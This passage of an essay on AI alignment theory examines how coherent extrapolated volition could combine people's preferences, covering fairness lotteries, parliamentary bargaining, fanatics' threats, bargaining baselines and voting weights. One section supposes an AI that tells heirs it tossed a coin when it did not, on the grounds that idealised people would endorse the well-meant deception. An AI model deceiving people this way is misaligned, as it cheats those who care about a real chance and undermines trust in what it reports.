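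One commenter asked Mennen how likely the bad choice was and how much harm it would do, since the possibility of a failure doesn't settle which method to use. Suppose that, in the piano example, the AI adds up the heirs' utilities and subtracts a tenth of the gap between them. The toss is then worth 0.9, because one heir always ends up with 1 and the other with 0. If a dealer offers each heir a utility of s, the offer is worth 2s. The AI goes against both heirs' preference for the toss only when s is between 0.45 and 0.5, and each heir then loses at most 0.05 in expected utility, which an egalitarian might accept. Unanimous preferences are also much rarer among billions of people, although they may concern the things that matter most.

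Mennen replied that the designers of an AI that could override everyone would be tempted to add an exception for unanimous preferences, which would be an improvement but would make the AI violate the axioms. Mennen is right about the violation. Suppose the dealer offers 0.47 to each heir, and Alice could instead get both the piano and the stool.

- The AI prefers the toss to the offer, because both heirs do.
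- It prefers the offer to giving Alice the piano and the stool, by 0.94 to 0.909.
- It prefers giving Alice the piano and the stool to the toss, by 0.909 to 0.9.

The designers have replaced a small, rare loss with circular preferences. This supports Mennen's view that there is no repair without a serious drawback, but not the claim that the original loss was unacceptable.

Mennen also thought that a weighted sum had no failure as convincing as this one. Another commenter suggested the utility monster as a counterexample, a being that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that the AI gives it everything. Mennen's answer was to give the monster a small weight, which works but leaves a good deal up to whoever sets the weights.

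A different reply is that people don't satisfy the axioms. Mennen saw no way to combine people's preferences without treating people as having underlying preferences that do, and another commenter expected extrapolation to supply these. But there may be several ways to supply them, and these might lead to different choices. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of CEV on an AI alignment reference site, describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could offer all three at once, measure which one this person would enjoy most, or work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular.

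*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* favours something like the second method, since it argues that Harsanyi's reasons for preferring informed preferences to actual ones should have led him to use happiness instead. Arbital would limit this, because on its view giving a vegetarian pepperoni is unhelpful even if pepperoni would taste best to them. So the utilities in the sum depend partly on how the AI revises people's preferences, and the theorem doesn't specify how it should.

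Other commenters thought fairness was worth breaking the axioms for. One imagined six people who all want the same slice of pie. Rolling a die seems fair, but an AI that satisfies the axioms can't prefer rolling the die to every one of its six possible outcomes. If one person likes pie twice as much as the others, giving that person the slice scores 2, while rolling the die averages about 1.17. The commenter concluded that most methods of combining preferences violate the VNM axioms at the group level, and that this is not inherently horrible.

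Mennen answered with a stronger version of Pareto that doesn't assume the AI satisfies the axioms. It requires that no other method give everyone a higher expected utility, whatever the odds of facing various choices. Maximin fails for the same reason that it failed with the aunt's cottage, but rolling the die passes if it is part of a policy. When all six people like pie equally, every way of sharing the chances has the same total utility. When one of them likes it twice as much, halving that person's weight makes the weighted totals equal again. The condition therefore allows the AI to roll the die but doesn't require it.

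In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky accepted that it is very hard to reach the Pareto frontier without adding up utilities, but he wasn't sure that adding them up was morally enough. The post argued that CEV conflicts with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few plausible conditions at once. One condition is that removing an option nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result. Yudkowsky doubted that this is morally required. He pictured an auction in which everyone has the same budget and can pay either to bring about an outcome or to prevent it. If a threatening option disappears, the people who were paying to prevent it have more to spend on other things, so the final choice may change.

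### What to do when wishes don't cohere

If people's wishes are too unpredictable or muddled, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. He allowed the programmers a small search for a version of CEV that gives a coherent answer, by varying how far to extrapolate and trying two orders of evaluation. If that failed, they would have to accept that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

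He had reasons to hope it would not come to this. More knowledge would remove disagreements about facts, and more thought would remove some bad solutions. He also expected love to be more coherent than hatred. People who hate each other's groups want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

When extrapolated people only partly disagree, Arbital recommends that the AI leave the disputed matter alone. If they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from that and let them choose their own toppings. This works for pizza because everyone can have a different topping. But if the AI leaves the piano alone because the heirs disagree, the piano stays in storage, even though both heirs would have preferred a coin toss. Doing nothing violates ex ante Pareto whenever the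 disagreement is only about which improvement to make.

Arbital gives a different answer for a similar case, in which two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. Its answer is to look for a kind that both of them like. If there isn't one, the next step is to find a kind that one likes and the other finds tolerable, and "flip a coin or something to decide who wins". Suppose Alice gets a utility of 1 from orange juice and 0.2 from apple, and Bob gets the reverse. The coin toss is worth 0.6 to each of them, and bringing nothing is worth 0.

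The AI can toss a coin without violating independence, as long as it doesn't rank the toss above both juices. If it adds up utilities, the two juices tie at 1.2, so it may toss a coin but, as with the piano, doesn't have to. If it uses the rule with k = 2, it can't rank the juices, and it may still toss a coin even if Bob's liking for apple falls to 0.9.

But when the totals tie, either AI could pour orange juice every day. After a hundred days Alice would have 100 and Bob 20, whereas daily tosses would give each about 60. Arbital presents CEV as what you would do if you were trying to help people without being a jerk, and someone who always poured orange juice would be a bit of a jerk. If the AI tosses the coin to avoid being a jerk, it strictly prefers the toss. It must then either violate independence or follow Broome and treat losing a fair toss as a different outcome from never having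 had a chance.

### Would wiser people still want the coin?

An AI might get its preference for the toss from the people it serves, but that preference might not survive extrapolation. If people want a lottery mainly to prevent favouritism, they might see no need for one once they knew that the AI was impartial. They might also work through the argument about the mother who pays for toss after toss, and decide that past chances don't matter. If all their preferences came to satisfy the axioms, Mennen's argument would apply in full, and the AI would need a coin only to break ties.

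It seems at least as likely that people would care more about fair chances. CEV extrapolates their wish to be better people, and many of them wish they were fairer. Machina's mother can explain why she won't toss again, and she loses no money, so reflection needn't change her mind. Economists and philosophers who know the proofs have argued about Diamond's example for almost sixty years and still disagree. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that CEV implies moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses our best selves would reject. The dispute about the coin doesn't seem to come from any of these. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes designing AI to help people flourish, likewise doesn't assume that extrapolation leads to a coherent endpoint.

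If everyone came to prefer the toss to either result, Harsanyi's theorem would no longer apply, and the AI would have to give up either independence or ex ante Pareto.

A mixed result is more likely, and the 2004 rule then favours the toss. In the example of the aunt who wanted to name a bench after one of her two late brothers, suppose some people would still want a coin toss after reflection and everyone else would be indifferent. Nobody opposes the toss, so the AI should hold it as long as the support exceeds c. The AI then ranks the toss above choosing either name directly, which violates independence, even though most people don't care. If the toss cost everyone a dollar, the indifferent people would oppose it and probably win.

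Extrapolation might also weaken people's concern for fairness. Yudkowsky considered that only a fifth of humanity might turn out to care about being nice. The rest might then let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent beings, or vote to stop counting the wishes of the nice fifth. He thought this was a real danger but refused to write a safeguard into the starting rule, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone else. The programmers could only decline to run the AI, or appoint someone who could look at the result and stop it.

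*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes CEV as "volitional all the way down" and proposes requirements, such as honesty, that even extrapolated wishes could not override. Without them, an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised people would endorse a well-meant deception. For example, it might tell Alice and Bob that it had tossed a coin when it hadn't. This would cheat heirs who care about having a chance, though it would satisfy any who care only about feeling fairly treated.

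### Goertzel's coherent aggregated volition

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to combine people's wishes without extrapolating them first. Yudkowsky had given the example of Fred, who decides to murder Steve out of hatred that he would disown if he were a better person, and had concluded that the murder isn't part of Fred's volition. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) argued that, by the same reasoning, an AI could decide that Fred doesn't really want to marry Susie, because his better self would disown his reasons for loving her. Fred might also develop in many different ways, and the AI would need to choose how to average the possible versions of him.

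Goertzel's AI starts with the goals and beliefs that people actually have. It treats each person's goals and beliefs as a single set, because the meaning of a goal depends on the person's beliefs. It then searches for one new set that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to people's own sets, and evidence for the beliefs it contains.

The result depends on how the AI measures each criterion and how much weight it gives them. The AI can even average the distances from people's views in many ways. Suppose Alice and Bob think that none of the aunt's estate should go to charity, and Carol thinks that 90 per cent should. The figure with the smallest average distance from their views is 0. If the AI squares the distances before averaging them, the best figure is 30 per cent, and if it raises them to a very high power, the best figure is close to 45 per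 cent. Goertzel regarded this choice of settings as an advantage. He expected people to argue about the settings, and suspected that CEV would have just as many if anyone spelled it out.

The method has no counterpart to the Pareto principle. If everyone shares a goal that is complicated or fits badly with their other goals, the AI may drop it to make the set of goals more compact or consistent. A set of goals can also be similar to everyone's without giving anyone what they want. Suppose one AI's goal is to fill 90 per cent of the universe with paperclips and another's is to fill 90 per cent with staples. A plan to make equal amounts of both is halfway between these goals but achieves neither, and both AIs would prefer a coin toss between the two.

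Goertzel had some evidence that extrapolation could go wrong. In experiments with a program for reasoning about probabilities, he started with an inconsistent set of beliefs and repaired them one at a time. The final beliefs were sometimes very far from the original ones, even when there was a consistent set close by. An AI that repaired Fred's wishes step by step might also turn him into someone he wouldn't recognise, though Goertzel acknowledged that his experiments were not quite the same as CEV.

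In 2012, Goertzel renamed the idea coherent blended volition, because people had confused aggregating with averaging. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he wanted a "conceptual blend", a term from creativity research for combining different ideas into a harmonious new one. A blend might suit Alice and Bob if, for example, they found they enjoyed playing duets on a shared piano. It would not help the paperclip and staple AIs, because each values only its own favourite item.

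## Parliaments, baselines and weights within coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 rule for CEV counts people's wishes about one proposal at a time, so people who care intensely about one question can't give way on others in return for getting what they want on that one. Arbital's later account allows such trades. It borrows a procedure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom designed for a single person unsure which moral theory is correct.

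### Bargaining before a vote

In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), Bostrom imagined a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability a person gives it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Under ordinary majority rule, someone 90 per cent confident in egoism would act as a complete egoist, because the egoist delegates would never need anyone else's votes. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives every delegation something to bargain with. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so the person never has to act on a lottery. If the person who was 90 per cent confident in egoism gave the other 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, Bostrom thought they might live selfishly but donate some income to research on preventing human extinction.

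Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and gave the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She is 40 per cent confident that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie she would enjoy most. She gives 30 per cent to a view that counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts clams too, and 20 per cent to one that forbids eating pork. If she followed her favourite theory, she would order the pie. Newberry and Ord expect her delegates to settle on the lentil curry, which isn't most delegates' first choice but is one that none strongly opposes.

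In CEV, each delegate represents an extrapolated person instead of a theory. Suppose 95 out of 100 people would slightly prefer a future where they can treat animals as they like, and the other five care a great deal about animals.

| Future | Each of the 95 | Each of the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's plan, animals harmed | 1 | 0 |
| Majority's plan, animals protected | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Minority's plan | 0 | 1 |
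| 95–5 lottery between the two sides' favourites | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Without a deal, the delegates expect the lottery in the last row. They all do better by voting to protect the animals and otherwise follow the majority's plan. A majority that was certain to win would have no reason to give up its 0.01. Arbital concludes that people who want to protect animals needn't try to seize control of the AI.

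### Why the parliament isn't an expected-utility maximiser

The parliament can violate transitivity. Newberry and Ord describe three equally likely theories that rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. In two-way votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

Deciding one question at a time can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose three people vote on three plans. Each plan gives two people a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, and each person loses once. All three plans pass, and everyone ends up 1 worse off than if none had. A single vote on the whole package would avoid this. Newberry and Ord think such a vote would be too complex to give people much practical guidance, though a superintelligent AI might manage it.

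Even with a single vote, the parliament has no fixed ranking of lotteries. Delegates compare each deal with what they expect if bargaining fails, so a terrible option can change the deal even though nobody chooses it. An agent that satisfies the VNM axioms isn't affected by an option it would reject.

Newberry and Ord see some of these departures as advantages of the parliament. They argue that weighted sums tend to pick options that one side loves and the other can barely accept, while a parliament can find a compromise that no set of weights would select. The dealer's offer of 0.45 to each heir is such a compromise, because any weights rank it below giving the piano to one of them. But the parliament favours these compromises less than it seems to. If Alice and Bob have one delegate each, both delegates expect 0.5 from the supposed lottery, so they should refuse the offer unless they dislike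 risk.

It can also fail a minority when no compromise exists. Suppose 51 delegates want Alice to have the piano and 49 want Bob to have it. They all vote as though the result were a 51–49 lottery, but Alice is certain to get the piano, so Bob's side never had the 49 per cent chance it bargained with. Newberry and Ord reply that, since the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they don't know the real rule. This is harder to justify in CEV, where the delegates speak for people who are supposed to know everything the AI knows.

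In a comment on *Value uncertainty and the singleton scenario*, one of the model's developers didn't find it very plausible that bargaining was the uniquely correct method, and offered it as a way to get the hard cases mostly right. That may be good enough for Kira's dinner, but it is a weak reason to use bargaining to decide everyone's future.

### What fanatics could demand

The parliament protects minorities by making everyone else consider what would happen if a minority won. Cederborg (2023) noticed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this gives the most bargaining power to whoever would do the most harm.

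Yudkowsky restated the problem with numbers. Suppose 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone but themselves. They aren't bluffing, and this is what they really want. Hell is worth −100 to each victim, heaven is worth 1, and a future with nothing in it is worth 0. If the delegates can't agree, each expects the result of letting a randomly chosen person decide everything. This is the random-dictator baseline, and for an ordinary person it is worth at most

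0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Ordinary people would therefore gain by handing over every resource in the universe in return for an outcome with utility 0 in which they are not harmed. Yudkowsky concluded that the 1 per cent could "steal the entire future".

They could, but whether they would depends on the bargaining rule, which the parliament leaves open. Suppose an ordinary person's utility equals the share of resources that ordinary people keep, and the fanatics value harmless control of everything as much as they value hell. The table shows the largest share the fanatics could take without pushing anyone below the baseline, and the share they would get under the Nash bargaining solution if each person's gain is a separate factor in the product.

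| Hell is worth | Largest acceptable share | Share under Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 11% | 1.1% |
| −100 | 100% | 2% |
| −1,000 | 100% | 11% |
| −10,000 | 100% | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's numbers, ordinary people would accept a complete surrender, but they would lose only 2 per cent under Nash's solution. This is little comfort, because a superintelligent AI could probably devise a hell far worse than −10,000.

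Cederborg's own example is more disturbing because the fanatics want to punish people, not just control resources. They think everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible, but they would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. If the maximum is worth −1,000,000 to a heretic, a 1 per cent chance of it lowers the baseline to about −9,999, and the heretics' delegates should vote for a certain punishment of −9,000. In Cederborg's lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, makes the heretic care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. The delegates would agree to this as long as the AI could think of a far worse punishment.

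The problem also arises with much smaller numbers. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested a version with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Suppose a share of the cake is worth 1, a spanking is worth −10, and the sadist has a one-in-five chance of deciding. Each of the others then has an expected utility of at most −1.2, so they would let the sadist have all the cake to avoid that risk.

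In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start from a random dictator. He said that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also thought that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even after long deliberation.

### Attempts to repair the vote

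Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers two simple repairs. One is to drop the imaginary lottery, so that delegates know the largest group will win. The fanatics then lose their power, but any united majority gains complete control. If 51 per cent of people thought it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, the AI would do it. A narrow majority in an ordinary country would rarely try this because it could start a civil war, but a majority with an AI to carry out its wishes would not face that risk.

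The other repair is to keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for actions that make nobody worse off. Cederborg objects that no action qualifies, since with billions of people, anything the AI does, including nothing, will make someone worse off. This depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the world without the AI, doing nothing makes nobody worse off, so at least one option is permitted. But someone who thinks it a moral disaster for a powerful AI to let heretics go unpunished could block almost every other option.

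Adding up utilities avoids bargaining, but the results depend on how the AI scales them. Cederborg criticises variance scaling, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation. Suppose Bob gives a utility of 1 to exactly one option and 0 to all the others. With n options, the standard deviation of his utilities is about 1/√n, so scaling puts his favourite about √n units above everything else. For a person whose utilities are spread evenly, the best option is only about 3.5 units above the worst, however many options there are. Bob therefore outweighs 8 billion such people once there are more than about 8 × 10²⁰ options, even if they all consider his favourite the worst. That isn't many options if each one is a complete plan for the world or a detailed design for another AI. The problem doesn't matter when one person uses variance scaling to compare moral theories, because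 that person is choosing among only a few actions.

Range scaling would limit Bob's favourite to 1 unit, but it would give the fanatics an advantage. If an ordinary person's scale runs from hell at −100 to heaven at 1, the step from nothing, at 0, to heaven is 1/101 of the range. For 99 people, these steps add up to 0.98. A single fanatic who values hell at 1, harmless control of the universe at 0.99 and everyone else's heaven at 0 would outweigh all 99 in a choice between control and heaven. If hell is worth −1,000 to the ordinary people, their total falls to about 0.1. As with Bob's dread of the mountain trek, fear of one option reduces the influence of a person's other preferences.

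### Ignoring hostile preferences

Cederborg proposed a more direct repair. The AI would count a preference about any person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten the heretics with hell, so the heretics would have no reason to vote for a lesser punishment.

The rule resembles Dworkin's objection to counting people's preferences about what others get, except that it keeps the kind ones. It is attractive because it removes the fanatics' wishes before any bargaining starts, whatever the baseline, but it leaves much unsettled. A fanatic might sincerely believe that suffering purifies the soul, and so claim to care about Steve's well-being. Extrapolation would correct any factual mistakes behind this belief, but perhaps not a different idea of what is good for people. The AI would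 also have to decide which preferences are about Steve. For example, someone might want to flood the valley where Steve lives without caring that he is there.

The rule can also conflict with Pareto. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a habit worth 1 to its owner, and each would value the end of the other's habit at 2, purely out of distaste. Both would gain 1 if both habits ended. If the AI ignores this distaste, both habits continue. It could do better by letting Alice approve of Bob's preference on condition that he approve of hers, but then it would need a way for people to bargain over their approval.

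Cederborg thinks that any AI that does what a group wants will lack this protection. Suppose everyone except Dave wants Dave to stop being the kind of person who likes to crack his knuckles. They all feel equally strongly, they have no other disagreements, and nobody cares about autonomy as such. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but one that gives people influence over preferences about themselves will leave him alone, so the two aims are different. Most real groups do care about autonomy, but Cederborg doesn't think that is enough, because Dave would then be safe only as long as enough other people wanted him to be.

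### Three baselines

Designers who want the AI to bargain on people's behalf must decide what happens if the bargaining fails. They could let a random dictator choose the outcome, default to the future that people would have had without the AI, or let everyone keep the share of the world's resources they now own.

Suppose there are 100 people and 100 units of resources. One person owns half and the others own equal shares of the rest. The AI can increase the total to 100,000 units, and nobody wants to hurt anyone. If utility is proportional to resources, Nash's solution gives these results.

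| Baseline | The owner gets | Each other person gets | Who gains bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 1,000 | 1,000 | People who would do the most harm if they ruled |
| No AI | 1,049 | 999.5 | People who would do well without the AI |
| Present shares | 50,000 | 505 | People who already own the most |

The random dictator baseline treats everyone alike here only because there are no fanatics. If the baseline is a world without the AI, fanatics can threaten only the harm they could have done anyway. The owner's advantage is small because the gains are so large compared with the owner's original fortune. But someone dying of a disease that only the AI could cure would accept almost any deal, and a general whose army could win a war without the AI could demand a lot. If the alternative to this AI is another group's AI, the baseline also depends on which group that is.

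Using present shares as the baseline protects whatever people have, including what a slaveholder has taken, and may not stop the fanatics. Yudkowsky also gives numbers for a case in which the resources that produce 1 unit of benefit can do 100 units of harm. Fanatics who own 1 per cent of everything can then do 1 unit of harm, slightly more than the 0.99 units of good that the rest can do for themselves. The total is again −0.01, this time without a lottery. A baseline of private shares therefore needs a rule against using them to hurt people.

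Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about whether future people will achieve most of what is valuable, also argues that threats could cause most of the future's value to be lost. If harm takes fewer resources to produce than benefit, this could happen even if people used only a small fraction of their resources to carry out threats. Laws against threats are one option, but according to the essay, some groups probably wouldn't agree to them. The essay also argues that it matters when people bargain. People who bargain now might be satisfied with comforts that the AI could easily provide, but once they have those, they may want as much of the universe as they can get.

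A guaranteed minimum would weaken the fanatics under any of these baselines. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes giving an AI a constitution to uphold instead of a final goal. The constitution would guarantee minimum welfare for everyone who now matters morally and preserve the institutions people need to keep developing their moral ideas. If the minimum were 0 on Yudkowsky's scale, the random-dictator baseline would rise from −0.01 to 0.99, and ordinary people would refuse to give up more than 1 per cent. But the designers would have to impose the minimum on the fanatics, who would never have agreed to it.

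### Equal weight for everyone alive

Arbital argues that every living person's wishes should have equal weight. It defends this as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without much discussion because it stands out to all of them. Alice would struggle to convince Carol that the AI should follow Alice's extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's, but Alice and Carol might agree to count everyone's.

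On this view, a being's welfare can matter even if the being is left out. The AI will protect animals if people would care about them after reflection. Giving animals their own votes might be a mistake that we couldn't correct, and some animals' extrapolated wishes might be horrible. The dead are left out because they can't withdraw their support for the project and because living people can choose to include them later. Young children and isolated tribes can't withdraw support either, but Arbital includes them because leaving them out would be unkind and would complicate the boundary.

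A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that equal weights are such an obvious choice. A rich person might propose weights based on present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter argued that if the aim is to prevent a fight, the natural choice is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.

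If the AI creates abundant resources, it can satisfy people who mainly want to live happy, normal lives, and it can satisfy some larger ambitions too. For example, Forethought imagines most people turning the Milky Way into an ordinary utopia while a minority of total utilitarians gets all the other galaxies. But as the commenter pointed out, many people care about what happens in the world as a whole, and such wishes compete for resources no matter how much there is.

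The disagreement continued in online discussions in late 2025. One side argued that CEV includes only humans because humans must cooperate to build it, and that people's concern for animals will be part of their own extrapolated wishes. Critics replied that a real bargain would give far more weight to heads of state and the employees of AI companies, and that nobody has ever settled a negotiation by weighing everyone in the world equally. Supporters of equal weights answered that people can easily check a simple rule in an AI's instructions, and that nearly any reasonable division would be much better than a race to control the AI. They pointed to democracy as evidence that powerful people can accept equal votes. But governments have had reasons to share power with people whose work they needed, and those reasons may disappear if AI does the work.

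Some participants also objected that if only a quarter of a future society's thinking, feeling members were human, it would seem morally wrong to count the others only as far as humans cared about them.

Dai's distinction between an AI built out of altruism and one built as a bargain matters here too, and Arbital appeals to both ideas. It excludes animals partly because they can't cause trouble, but includes isolated tribes, who can't either. Equal weights are a reasonable way to be impartial if CEV is an act of altruism, but if it is a bargain, the weights have to reflect what people could get without it, which may be very little for isolated tribes. Neither idea supports the random-dictator baseline. An altruist wouldn't reward people for wanting to do harm, and a negotiator wouldn't make concessions for a 1 per cent chance of ruling the universe that the fanatics don't have.

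### A vote for the contributors

Arbital returns to Yudkowsky's worry that most people might not care about being nice, and calls it the problem of "selfish bastards". In its version, 90 per cent of humanity would get so much out of hurting artificial people that a parliament wouldn't protect the minority who object. Cederborg's rule might not help either, because the victims wouldn't be among the people whose wishes the AI started with.

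If the builders could rewrite the result, they would be tempted to take over the future themselves. Arbital therefore suggests giving the people who contributed to the project a vote that can only approve or reject it:

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV. It removes any worry these extrapolated people have about the coming vote, so that the vote can't influence what they want.
2. It works out the CEV of the contributors alone, weighted by how much each contributed, and asks whether everyone's CEV is too horrible to allow. If not, the AI carries it out.
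3. If the contributors reject it, the AI works out a fallback. This again starts with all living people, but drops any part of their extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on the fallback. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors' extrapolated selves must ignore any chance of getting something better by voting no. Otherwise they could reject an acceptable future just to reach the fallback. Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice, since people who think it is fine to act without regard for others can't complain when the builders do the same to them.

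This would probably stop Cederborg's fanatics if they had bargained their way to a future of torture. Ordinary contributors would reject it, and the fallback would leave out the fanatics' wish to punish. It is less useful against smaller demands. If the fanatics had taken a tenth of the universe for harmless purposes, the contributors might find the result unfair but not horrible, in which case they would have to approve it.

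The AI would still need a way to combine the contributors' wishes, so the questions about weights and baselines come up again within a smaller and richer group. The vote also protects people unequally, because a funder can help stop a future that contributors find horrible, while someone from an isolated tribe counts in everyone's CEV but has no vote on whether to run it.
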